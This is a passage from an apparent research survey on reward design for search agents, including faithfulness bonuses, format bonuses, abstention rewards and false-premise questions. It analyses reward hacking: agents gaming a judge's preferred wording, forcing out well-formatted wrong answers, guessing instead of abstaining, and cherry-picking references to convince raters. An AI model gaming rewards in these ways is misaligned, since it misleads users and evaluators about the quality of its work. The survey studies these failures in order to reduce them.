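Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, examined whether the written reasoning of Search-R1 agents fits what they search for, find and answer. They call this faithfulness and define three kinds:

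- Think-search faithfulness: the query follows from a gap in knowledge that the preceding reasoning identified.
- Information-think faithfulness: the reasoning after a search is a valid summary of the retrieved passages or a valid deduction from them.
- Think-answer faithfulness: the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

A judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the first two. For the third, a program checked whether the answer's text appeared in the reasoning. That check can reject a paraphrase and can pass an answer that the agent mentioned without giving a reason for it.

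The agents' reasoning often didn't follow from the passages they retrieved, although their queries nearly always followed from their reasoning. Information-think faithfulness measures how well the reasoning follows from the passages. On HotpotQA, a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent scored 0.673 out of 1 on this measure when trained with PPO, Search-R1's default method, and 0.580 when trained with GRPO. Xu and colleagues blame the answer-correctness reward, but the audit covered only trained agents, so the model may have been no better before training.

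Their remedy, VERITAS, adds two small bonuses to the reward:

reward = 0.9 × correct + 0.05 × information-think score + 0.02 × think-answer score

A right answer earns 0.90 even with unfaithful reasoning, while a wrong answer with perfectly faithful reasoning earns 0.07, so the bonuses are far too small to make a wrong answer worthwhile.

On multi-hop questions, the average information-think score rose from 0.467 to 0.842. The paper's introduction gives a much smaller improvement, 15.3%, and doesn't reconcile the two figures. Average accuracy over seven question sets barely changed, from 43.1% with the answer-only reward to 43.4% with both bonuses. Xu and colleagues claim that better faithfulness leads to higher accuracy, but the agent with both bonuses beat Search-R1 on only two of the seven sets. The think-answer bonus alone lowered average accuracy to 41.2%. Faithful reasoning is still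 worth having if accuracy doesn't fall, because a user may read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer.

The improvement in faithfulness is harder to interpret because the same judge supplied the training reward and scored the results. The judge was a smaller model that Xu and colleagues had trained to imitate Claude's judgments. One of the researchers checked 50 examples by hand and agreed with the judge on 92%, but those examples came from Search-R1 agents that had never trained against it. An agent that has trained against the judge may have learned phrases that the judge tends to accept. Having a second judge, or people who don't know which agent they are reading, score the results could test for this.

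Faithful reasoning also doesn't rule out confirmatory search. An agent that had wrongly settled on Uttarakhand in the state bird question could look up that state's bird, report it accurately and pass all three checks.

### Rewarding good sub-questions

*SubSearch* (Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke) rewards an agent for splitting a question well. One of the paper's questions is whether China CITIC Bank or UniCredit has more branches. A good split asks for each bank's branch count separately.

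SubSearch scores the split without a judge model. It compares the vectors of queries and documents, as a dense retriever does. Its answerability score is the average similarity between a sub-question and the top three documents it retrieves. Its decomposition score is the average of two parts:

- Coverage: how similar the sub-questions, averaged together, are to the original question.
- Split: how similar each sub-question is to the original, multiplied by one minus its average similarity to the other sub-questions.

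In an invented example, two sub-questions each have a similarity of 0.8 to the original and 0.3 to each other. Coverage is then about 0.99 and split is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, for a decomposition score of about 0.78. An agent that sends the original question twice still scores 0.5, because coverage is 1 and split is 0.

The answerability score is easier to exploit. A page about UniCredit's history may be nearly as similar to the question about branches as a page that gives the number. An agent could also use a sentence from a page it has already read as a query, which would probably retrieve a very similar document and give the agent no new information. Petcu and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

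These scores affect the reward only when the final answer is wrong:

reward = correct + β × (1 − correct) × average of the two scores + format bonus

During training, the weight β is larger when the model has recently been getting answers wrong. Petcu and colleagues chose this adaptive design because a simple weighted sum penalised right answers reached through poor sub-questions. After 400 training steps, the weighted sum gave 26.9% accuracy on HotpotQA and the adaptive version gave 35.1%. SubSearch can help an agent learn from failed attempts, but it doesn't discourage successful shortcuts, because a correct guess earns as much as a correct answer from careful research.

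The effect of adding the answerability score depended on the kind of question. It raised accuracy from 30.5% to 35.6% on the multi-hop questions in HotpotQA, but lowered it from 44.3% to 42.0% on Natural Questions, which has mostly simple factual questions.

A 3-billion-parameter base model that had not been trained to follow instructions averaged 36.7% on seven question sets when trained with the full SubSearch reward, compared with 31.2% when trained with the Search-R1 reward. However, only the SubSearch reward in this comparison included a bonus for correct formatting.

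### What a format bonus does on its own

In their later study, Jin and colleagues separately measured the effect of the format bonus, which rewards the agent for using the required markers correctly. With a bonus of 0.2, a correct attempt earns 1 if it is well formatted and 0.8 if it isn't, while a wrong attempt earns 0.2 if it is well formatted and 0 if it isn't.

The table gives average accuracy on the same seven question sets for base models.

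| Base model | Training method | Answer-only reward | With format bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | PPO | 30.3% | 38.9% |
| 3 billion parameters | GRPO | 31.2% | 38.2% |
| 7 billion parameters | PPO | 43.1% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion parameters | GRPO | 35.0% | 42.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | PPO | 47.9% | 45.9% |
| 14 billion parameters | GRPO | 46.2% | 49.1% |

The second row is the closest comparison for SubSearch, with the same base model, training method and training questions. Adding only the format bonus gave 38.2%, slightly above SubSearch's 36.7%. The two teams ran their experiments separately, so the gap may not mean much. But SubSearch's advantage over Search-R1 may come largely from its format bonus. With the instruction-tuned version of the model, SubSearch scored below Search-R1 on all seven sets. VERITAS and Search-R1 with a format bonus both averaged 43.4%.

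The bonus helps most when a model doesn't yet know how to call the search engine. Among models already trained to follow instructions, it raised average accuracy in three of six comparisons and lowered it in the other three. Jin and colleagues found that accuracy fell when the bonus was too large. Under their formula, a bonus above 0.5 would reward a well-formatted wrong answer more than a badly formatted right one.

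Jin and colleagues then added a retrieval bonus of 0.1 for wrong, well-formatted attempts in which a retrieved passage contained the reference answer. Average accuracy fell in three of four comparisons, by as much as 4.9 points, and rose by 0.3 points in the fourth. They suggest that the agent already learns to write useful queries from the answer reward, because it usually needs to find the evidence before it can answer. Wang and colleagues got better results from a retrieval reward in DeSA, but they used it in a separate stage before training on answers. A retrieval bonus may help an agent start searching but may hinder it once it also has to learn to answer.

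### The search engine matters too

Changing the search engine affected accuracy more than most of these bonuses did. Jin and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter base model with four search engines and tested each agent with the engine it had trained on. Average accuracy was 24.1% with random passages, 35.2% with BM25, 43.0% with E5, which compares meanings, and 37.9% with a faster, approximate version of E5. The BM25 agent learned to search more as training went on, apparently to compensate for poor results. A bonus or penalty tuned with one search engine may therefore have a different effect with another.

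In the same study, Jin and colleagues took agents trained with different search engines and swapped the engines at test time, which helps show whether agents learn queries that work only with their own engine. They used three sets with 512 questions in total. Averaged over the three sets, the BM25-trained agent scored 26.5% with BM25, while the E5-trained agent scored 29.1%. With E5, the BM25-trained agent scored 33.5% and the E5-trained agent 32.6%. Neither agent beat the other with its own engine, which is some evidence that they had not learned queries specific to that engine. But the sets are small, and the scores don't measure whether the queries kept all of the users' conditions.

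Switching the same agents from E5 to Google at test time helped most on SimpleQA, where average accuracy rose from 25.9% to 58.2%. With Google, they could search the live web instead of a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

### Learning when not to search

Some developers try to prevent needless searches by reducing the agent's reward for every search it makes. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *AdaSearch* that an agent can then earn more reward by skipping searches it needs. Their method first trains the agent to solve problems, then trains it to decide whether to search.

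In the first stage, the model practises answering the same questions both from memory and with a search engine, and is rewarded for correct answers in both cases. The developers then have the model answer each question several times from memory. If the share of correct answers reaches a set threshold, they label the question as answerable from memory. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether it needs to search and earns a reward if its decision matches the label.

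In use, the agent first decides whether its memory is sufficient to answer the question. If it decides that it is, it answers without searching. Otherwise it starts the usual search loop. Users can read its reasons for the decision, which they can't do when an agent simply starts searching.

Before training their own agent, Lin and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent and found that it searched on every question, although it could have answered 27.6% of them from memory. They scored its search decisions with F1, which combines how often a given type of decision is right with what share of the cases calling for that decision the agent catches. The score was 0 because they applied F1 to decisions not to search, and Search-R1 never made one. F1 for decisions to search would have been about 0.84 on the same results, so the 0 makes the agent's judgment look worse than it was.

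AdaSearch made better search decisions and answered more questions correctly than the methods that penalize searching. It was slightly less accurate than always searching, as expected, since even a usually reliable memory is sometimes wrong.

The threshold doesn't account for how well a search would have worked. If the model answers a question correctly 60% of the time from memory and would do so 90% of the time with a search, a label based on a 50% threshold would still train it not to search. The labels also don't distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses, and they become outdated when the facts change.

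AdaSearch rewards answering without any search, which other researchers, such as Wang and colleagues in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, count as a failure. Skipping the search may be sensible when a user wants a quick fact, but even a correct answer from memory is inadequate for a user who wants a source.

### Questions that an agent can't guess

Developers can also make shortcuts less rewarding by choosing different training questions. If the model can't answer from memory, guessing will seldom earn a reward. The SearchArt project discards questions that a model answers without searching, and MTA-Agent discards those that a single search resolves.

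In *QuarkMedSearch*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) built a closed-book check into the writing of questions for a Chinese medical search agent. A model writes each question from a chain of facts about a rare medical topic, searching the web for more facts to add. After each new version, a strong model tries to answer without tools, and if it succeeds, the writing model revises the question. The team keeps only questions that the strong model can't answer this way and that need more than ten steps, then replaces names and dates with vaguer descriptions.

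Tongyi Deep Research made an average of 27.2 tool calls on a sample of these questions and 32.3 on BrowseComp, counting only questions that it answered correctly at least once. The new questions therefore seem to need about as much searching as BrowseComp's. But an agent can search for a long time without using every clue. The team's final check has a similar weakness. It keeps a question only if several search agents all reach the expected answer, but they could all take the same shortcut.

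### Questions that need all of their evidence

Some projects train a model to write the questions. In Dr. Zero, one model, the proposer, writes questions and earns a reward when they are difficult for another model, the solver. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced Dr. Zero and examined questions labelled as needing several linked facts. A 3-billion-parameter proposer wrote 20,201 such questions but ran a search for only one of them. For 96.4% of them, the answer was already in the passage the proposer had started from. One question labelled as needing three steps was "What is the fundamental group of a topological group G?", and a sentence in the starting passage gave the answer.

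A solver can fail on a question because it is vague or obscure, so difficulty is a poor measure of how much evidence the question needs. Dr. Free measures the need for evidence more directly. It gives the proposer a chain of linked facts and a passage for each link. A third model, called the anchor, then calculates how likely the correct answer is when it sees all the passages and when it sees only part of the evidence. The anchor starts as a copy of the original model. The margin is:

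margin = log-likelihood of the answer with all passages − highest log-likelihood with any shortcut

The shortcuts are having only the starting passage, the results of one search on the whole question, any single later passage from the chain, or no passages at all. Dr. Free averages the log-likelihood over the answer's tokens so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

One generated question asks which high-speed rail line serves the station at the end of Japan's Ōfunato Line. The chain runs from the Ōfunato Line to Ichinoseki Station and then to the Tōhoku Shinkansen. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity the answer counts as a single token.

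| What the anchor sees | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| No passages | 0.02 |
| Ōfunato Line passage only | 0.05 |
| Results of one search | 0.10 |
| Ichinoseki Station passage only | 0.20 |
| Tōhoku Shinkansen passage only | 0.08 |
| All passages | 0.80 |

The best shortcut gives 0.20, so the margin is ln 0.80 − ln 0.20 = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dr. Free converts a positive margin into a reward that can't exceed 3:

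reward = 3 × tanh(margin ÷ 3) ≈ 1.30

If the station's page named both lines, that page alone might give 0.85. The margin would then be about −0.06, and the question would earn only a small format bonus. The margin of one question that Qian and colleagues print fell in the same way, from +9.754 without the single-passage shortcuts to −0.117 with them.

Three Dr. Free training runs with a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 37.1% accuracy on seven question sets, compared with 32.6% reported for Dr. Zero. Part of the gain came from the ready-made chains of facts. When Qian and colleagues kept those chains but rewarded difficulty, accuracy was 34.3%, compared with 37.5% in the main Dr. Free run. They also had GPT-4o attempt 100 questions from each method using only the shortcuts. It correctly answered 2% to 5% of the Dr. Free questions, depending on the shortcut. For Dr. Zero, it correctly answered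 between 17% with no passages and 88% with a single passage.

This is good evidence that the reward reduced the shortcuts it targeted, but the audit didn't cover others. In a chain of three facts, two passages might be enough to answer the question, and neither the reward nor the audit tests pairs. The margin also depends on the ratio between probabilities, so a question whose answer has a probability of 0.04 with all the evidence and 0.01 with the best shortcut gets the same 1.39, even though the evidence barely supports the answer.

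Shortcuts also remain in some of the printed examples. One question asks for "the creator of the James Bond novels" and adds a long description of an airport named after him, but many people could answer "Ian Fleming" from the mention of the novels alone.

Dr. Free changes the questions but still trains the solver on answer correctness alone. Qian and colleagues report the solver's accuracy but don't measure whether it takes fewer shortcuts.

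### When the bonus becomes the target

QuarkMedSearch originally gave a bonus for any well-formatted answer, even a wrong one. To earn it, the agent learned to force out an answer before it ran out of space, whether or not the answer was right. QuarkMedSearch then changed the reward so that a correct, well-formatted answer earns 1, a correct but badly formatted one earns 0.8, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

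GRPO makes the effect of such a bonus especially strong on hard questions. If all four attempts at a question fail but two end with a well-formatted wrong answer, those two get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, no matter how small the bonus is. SAGE's tiny penalty for copied queries had such a large effect for the same reason. The model can then learn only to earn the format bonus from that question. Under the new rule, all four attempts earn 0, so the model learns nothing from them.

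The new rule stops rewarding wrong answers, but guessing still earns more reward on average than admitting ignorance. Some incentive for reward hacking therefore remains, although Lin and colleagues say the rule eliminates it. The developers don't publish a comparison of results with and without the rule, so its effect on accuracy is unknown. The next section covers rewards for abstention, which are intended to reduce the incentive to guess.

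Jin and colleagues gave a format bonus for wrong answers too, and it often helped. Their results may differ from QuarkMedSearch's because their base models still had to learn the format. The QuarkMedSearch agent had already learned it from worked examples, so it had little left to learn from the bonus.

Qian and colleagues found a related problem in Dr. Free when they kept the same anchor for a second round of training. The solver's training reward rose above that of a solver trained with an updated anchor, but its score on separate validation questions fell from 0.363 to 0.243. With the updated anchor, the validation score fell only from 0.378 to 0.373. Qian and colleagues think the proposer had learned to write questions that suited the old anchor, which made them easy for the solver but taught it little. Dr. Free therefore replaces the anchor with the latest solver after each round.

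### Judges make mistakes and cost money

A judge model can detect things that simple formulas miss, but its errors add up over a long trajectory. The judge in VERITAS matched Claude on 89.9% of its test cases. If its errors were independent, it would match Claude on every step of a three-step trajectory about 73% of the time, and on every step of a 40-step trajectory about 1.4% of the time.

A judge's random errors partly cancel out when the reward averages many judgments. Predictable errors are more dangerous because training can reinforce whatever wording causes them. For example, if a judge tends to accept any reasoning that begins by restating the retrieved passage, the agent may learn to restate passages without otherwise changing how it reasons.

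Cost is the other limit. Xu and colleagues trained their smaller judge because getting the millions of judgments needed for training from Claude would have been too slow and expensive. CaRR's judge processes less text because it skips the search steps, but this means it can't assess them. Long trajectories make this trade-off worse because they contain more steps to check and more text to process.

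Dr. Free and SubSearch need no judge during training because they calculate likelihoods or similarities instead. On the same hardware, 50 rounds of proposer training took 0.82 hours with Dr. Free and 7.88 hours with Dr. Zero, which has to run the solver repeatedly to estimate difficulty. However, a likelihood or similarity score is only a rough measure of whether a page supports an answer.

### The remedies compared

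The last column lists ways an agent or question writer could game each remedy. Most follow from how the reward works, and nobody has yet measured how often they occur.

| Remedy | Shortcut addressed | Evidence | Remaining way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness bonuses (VERITAS) | Reasoning that ignores the retrieved evidence | Large rise in faithfulness, scored by the judge used in training; accuracy about the same | Use wording that the judge favors, or reason faithfully from pages about a wrong guess |
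| Sub-question scores (SubSearch) | Poor sub-questions in failed attempts | Better on HotpotQA, worse on Natural Questions; no better on average than a format bonus alone | Write sub-questions that closely match easily found pages |
| Format bonus | Malformed searches | Higher average accuracy in 8 of 12 comparisons | Give well-formatted wrong answers |
| Format bonus for correct answers only (QuarkMedSearch) | Forced answers that earn the bonus | No published comparison with the old rule | Guess when the evidence runs out |
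| Retrieval bonus | Poor queries in failed attempts | Lower average accuracy in 3 of 4 comparisons | Put likely answers into the queries |
| Trained search decision (AdaSearch) | Needless searches, and skipping needed ones to avoid a penalty | Better decisions than with search penalties; slightly less accurate than always searching | Rely on lucky guesses or outdated memories |
| Closed-book filter (QuarkMedSearch) | Answering from memory | Questions need nearly as many tool calls as BrowseComp | Use shortcuts that the filter doesn't test |
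| Evidence margin (Dr. Free) | Questions that need only part of their evidence | Each tested shortcut works on 2–5% of questions; higher accuracy than Dr. Zero | Write questions that suit the anchor or need only two of three passages |

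## What happens to questions that have no short, certain answer?

Training questions for search agents usually have one correct answer that an agent can find, but many of the questions people ask don't. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state, "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" has no answer yet, and "How many eggs do tigers lay?" rests on a false premise. Other questions have several defensible answers, or an answer that nobody has put on the web.

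Suppose a parent asks an agent which type of sugar makes children hyperactive. Blind trials have generally found that sugar doesn't affect children's behavior, so the question's premise is false. An agent trying to name a type of sugar might search for "sugar type hyperactivity children", find pages that blame high-fructose corn syrup, and answer with that. It could cite those pages accurately, and its answer would fit the question as worded. An agent that tested the premise would search for "does sugar cause hyperactivity controlled trial" and tell the parent what the trials found.

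When a user openly offers a wrong guess, as in the fictional worlds described earlier, the agent can see that it is a guess, but a false premise is stated as part of the question. If every training question has a true premise, checking the premise uses up searches and never earns reward.

### When guessing pays

Suppose an agent has a chance p of being right. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns a, and a wrong answer costs c. Answering then earns more on average than abstaining when:

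p > (a + c) ÷ (1 + c)

| Reward for abstaining | Cost of a wrong answer | Answering pays when the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 30% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 75% |

The first row is the usual answer-correctness reward, which favors guessing even when the chance of being right is only 1%. That may suit someone trying to remember a film title, but someone looking up a drug dose would want a much higher confidence threshold. The right threshold depends on how much an error would harm the user, and training questions don't normally include that information.

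In *BAPO*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on correctness makes agents less willing to abstain. They compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a ReSearch agent that other researchers had trained from it. They gave both models 80 multi-hop questions and told them to answer "I don't know" if they couldn't solve one. The original model had an accuracy of 41.25% and an abstention rate of 18.75%, compared with 51.25% and 3.65% for the trained agent.

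In whole questions, right answers rose from 33 to 41, wrong answers rose from 32 to 36, and abstentions fell from 15 to about 3. The trained agent had less reason to abstain because it could solve more questions, but it abstained on only about 3 of the 39 it didn't get right, compared with 15 of 47 for the original model. This is fairly direct evidence that training weakened the useful habit of abstaining, although it comes from a small test of one pair of models.

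### Rewards for abstaining

An agent can also game the obvious remedy, a reward for abstaining. Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.5 for abstaining whenever no attempt in the group was right. The model began to abstain by default on hard questions, and its accuracy improved less than with the ordinary reward.

This could happen because each attempt that abstains makes abstaining more attractive for the rest of its group. In a group of eight, if the other seven attempts all give an answer, abstaining earns nothing when any of them is right. Abstaining is then worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below about 15%. If the other seven all abstain, the threshold rises to 50%.

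BAPO, the method Liu and colleagues propose, mostly withholds the reward for abstaining until accuracy stops improving. Even then, it gives no such reward on questions where the agent's attempts produce many different answers, which the researchers take as a sign that the agent is still exploring. But the agent may instead be guessing, and a user would probably prefer it to abstain.

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, use a reward that changes with the question and over the course of training. They call the method Abstention-Aware Reinforcement Learning, or AWA-RL. They first measure how often a version of the agent that doesn't abstain gets each training question right. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns:

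1 − (success rate)^courage − adjustment

Success rates below 0.05 count as 0.05. The developers set courage between 0 and 1, and a lower value reduces the reward for abstaining. With courage at 0.2 and no adjustment, abstaining earns about 0.45 on a question that the agent gets right 5% of the time, 0.24 at 25%, and 0.02 at 90%. The agent therefore earns more on average by answering when its chance of being right is above about 25%.

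The adjustment depends on how often the agent abstains across a batch of questions. The reward for abstaining falls, to as low as −1, if the agent abstains more than the success rates predict, and rises if it abstains less.

The agent also has to cite passages, and a judge model scores these citations in two ways. It rewards coverage, which is whether the cited passages contain all the facts needed to reach the answer. It also penalises irrelevant citations, since an agent could otherwise maximise coverage by citing everything it retrieved. The software rescales each score within the group, then adds them with a weight of 2 for the outcome, 3 for coverage and −1 for irrelevant citations. The judge checks coverage against a list of supporting facts for each question, and most questions from users wouldn't have such a list.

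The table shows average results on three sets of multi-hop questions for a 7-billion-parameter agent that had first learned from worked examples. The share of wrong answers is what remains after subtracting right answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, courage 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
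| AWA-RL, courage 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

With courage set to 0.2, AWA-RL cut wrong answers by 15.7 points and right answers by 2.3 points. The fixed reward left about as many wrong answers but cut right answers by 6.4 points, so tying the reward to the question seems to help. About a third of the answers the AWA-RL agent gave were still wrong.

Without the worked examples, a fixed reward of only 0.05 for abstaining made the agent abstain on 99.9% of questions. A likely cause is GRPO's rescaling of rewards, which gives a lone abstention among wrong answers the same advantage as a lone right answer. AWA-RL avoided this collapse. Also without the examples, it raised abstentions from 1.7% to 24.6%, while wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 29.5% and right answers fell from 49.3% to 45.9%.

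Zhang and colleagues also added unanswerable questions to the training set without rewarding abstention on the others. When the unanswerable questions made up 30% of the set, the agent without worked examples abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, while the agent with them abstained on 1.8%.

Every test question in this study had an answer, and the team had removed training questions that the agent always got wrong. AWA-RL therefore teaches an agent to recognise when it is likely to fail, not when the question is faulty. An agent could, for example, be very confident about the type of sugar. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their method may make models refuse more often on subjects they know poorly, such as minority cultures.

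### False premises and missing answers

Xie and colleagues tested nine models, with and without a search tool, on 1,188 questions from existing datasets, half of them unanswerable. They counted a response as an abstention if it withheld a direct answer, for example by expressing uncertainty or pointing out that the question was unanswerable.

With search, average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%. Xie and colleagues report that abstention on the unanswerable questions fell by 12.8% in relative terms, but much of that drop comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The table shows the average abstention rate on unanswerable questions with and without Hermes3-3B.

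| Type of question | All nine: no search | All nine: search | Without Hermes3-3B: no search | Without Hermes3-3B: search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 65.0% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| False premise | 69.6% | 60.7% | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| Missing context | 27.7% | 22.0% | 27.1% | 23.2% |

For the other eight models, search barely changed abstention when the answer was unknown and reduced it by about 4 points on each of the other two types of question. The low abstention rates on questions with missing context are a bigger concern, because models answered most of these directly even without search. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports a similar result from *DiscoBench*, another test of search agents, in which agents tended to notice factual errors in a question more easily than ambiguity about which person or thing it referred to.

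Whether a model abstains seems to depend heavily on what its search returns. The models abstained 89% to 99% of the time when all the relevant documents indicated that a question had no answer, but only 16% to 20% of the time when all of them seemed to support an answer. These figures compare different questions, some of which may have been easier to recognise as faulty. Documents indicating that a question had no answer made up only 13% to 22% of what the models retrieved for unanswerable questions. People write far more about what is known than about what isn't, so an agent may have to search specifically for doubts about a premise to find any.

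Telling six models that they could abstain raised their average abstention rate from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain after a conversation containing only answerable questions. Training only on answerable questions might have a similar effect, but Xie and colleagues tested finished models, so their experiments can't show what the models learned from training.

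More reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) found that reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false presuppositions in questions about health, science and general knowledge. They were only 2% to 11% more accurate than other models, and how strongly the question expressed the presupposition still affected them.

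An agent could check every premise before answering. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) studies a method in which a model lists a question's presuppositions and marks each as true or false. The paper reports that weak checking makes answers to general questions worse. Suppose 5% of questions have a false premise, and a checker catches all of them but also rejects 10% of sound questions. It would challenge 14.5% of all questions, and about two-thirds of those challenges would be mistaken.

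### Questions that an agent needs to ask about

When a question is ambiguous, the best response may be to ask the user what they meant. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether search agents do this. Each of its 210 questions is about a little-known target that resembles something much better known. For example, a question might describe a minor novelist using only details that also fit a famous one. The agent isn't given the details that distinguish the two, but it can ask a simulated user about them, who replies "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

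GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of the 17 models, at 13.73%. The next table gives accuracy for the eight models that Deng and colleagues also tested with different tools, and with the hidden details supplied from the start.

| Model | Search only | Asking only | Search and asking | Details supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.5% | 25.2% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.3% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
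| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.3% | 15.2% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 6.7% | 14.3% | 7.1% | 64.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.3% | 12.4% | 10.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 40.9% |
| Kimi-K2 | 7.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 53.4% |

Seven of the eight models did worse when they could both search and ask than when they could only ask, though Kimi-K2's scores were almost the same. GPT-5 lost nearly half its accuracy when it gained a search tool. The agents may have searched when they should have asked, or they may have found pages about the better-known alternative and relied on those. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations, but either behavior would mislead a user who had left something out of the question.

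In a separate test, forcing GPT-5 to ask at least eight questions before answering raised its accuracy from 20% to 40%, so it could use the answers it got. Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly. GPT-4o-mini asked questions in 74% of its turns without being forced but scored only 7.1%, so an agent also has to choose useful questions. The yes-or-no format makes this harder than in normal conversation, but GPT-5 reached only 25.7% even when the simulated user could reply freely.

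Deng and colleagues report that scores on BrowseComp rose from about 10% to 70% over 15 months, while newer models did no better than older ones on their own test. They interpret this as a blind spot in how developers build agents. That may be right, but their choice of questions could explain part of the flat trend. They revised any question that at least two of three recent models, including GPT-5, could answer without asking the user, which made the test harder for newer models in particular. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the comparison can't show whether answer-correctness training made any of them less likely to ask.

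### Evidence chosen to convince a rater

For questions with several defensible answers, developers need a reward other than correctness. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), an early OpenAI project, used human preferences. The researchers gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and trained it mainly on questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The model collected quotations as it browsed and wrote a paragraph that cited them. People then chose the better of two answers, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Raters preferred the best system's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time.

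The raters judged whether the references supported the answer and didn't have to research the question themselves. Nakano and colleagues warn that this gives a model an incentive to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't represent the evidence fairly. In the sugar example, three articles blaming corn syrup could look like strong support to a rater who never sees the trials.

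Nakano and colleagues saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish would lead to success, it replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. This is weak evidence that the reward was responsible, because the model may have inherited the habit from GPT-3. The incentive still exists, though, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They suggest debate, a method in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim.

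### From short answers to long reports

Training on short answers may help with open questions too. It can teach an agent to keep searching, follow a chain of facts and change direction after a failed query, which are skills any researcher needs. In the CaRR experiment, training on answer correctness slightly improved the agent's long reports.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) provide broader but less controlled evidence in *DR Tulu*. They tested open search agents, which they describe as trained mainly on short-answer questions, on four sets of tasks that call for long responses. Search-R1 averaged 14.9 points and ASearcher 10.3, both well below the 36.5 that the ordinary model Qwen3-8B scored with simple retrieval. But WebExplorer scored 44.4 and Tongyi Deep Research 50.0, so training on short answers doesn't rule out decent long responses. The agents differ in size, base model and other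 training, so the scores can't show how much the short-answer training helped or hurt. None of the agents produced citations, which lowered their scores on one of the four sets.

Shao and colleagues also varied the worked examples used to prepare their agent, DR Tulu. Removing the long-form examples made its reports much worse, while removing the short-answer examples barely affected them. Short-answer examples alone were therefore poor preparation for writing reports, though this experiment used supervised learning, not an answer-correctness reward. Later reinforcement learning on long-form questions alone raised the agent's average accuracy on three short-answer tests from 58.0% to 61.3%, so skills did carry over in that direction.

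Reports are harder to reward than short answers. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) points out that a report can succeed on some criteria and fail on others, such as covering the evidence, handling contradictions and expressing the right amount of uncertainty, so a single fixed score is rarely enough. DR Tulu scores each report against a list of criteria that a language model writes for that question, using search results. During training, the language model also compares the agent's latest attempts and adds new criteria. Some of these penalize tricks that appear in those attempts, such as copying retrieved text word for word so that the citations match perfectly.

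DR Tulu's average score on the report benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 65.6 with this training. However, Shao and colleagues found that a higher reward during training didn't always mean better benchmark results. Their criteria could reward an agent for challenging a false premise, but only if the model that writes the criteria detects it.

Persistent searching also has a drawback when there is nothing to find. Xie and colleagues found that a deep research version of OpenAI's o4-mini answered more of the answerable questions correctly than GPT-4o-mini without search, but abstained less often on the unanswerable ones. It also used more than 221 times as much computation per correct response.

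None of these studies compares an agent before and after short-answer training on real user questions. Liu and colleagues made a before-and-after comparison, but with benchmark questions. Xie and colleagues took their faulty questions from existing datasets, and acknowledge that real ones may be worded differently or be unanswerable in other ways. Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu partly on real queries from the Search Arena collection, which could supply questions for a before-and-after comparison. These wouldn't come with reference answers, so reviewers would have to judge whether each agent had tested the premise, asked about anything unclear and reported the evidence against its conclusion.
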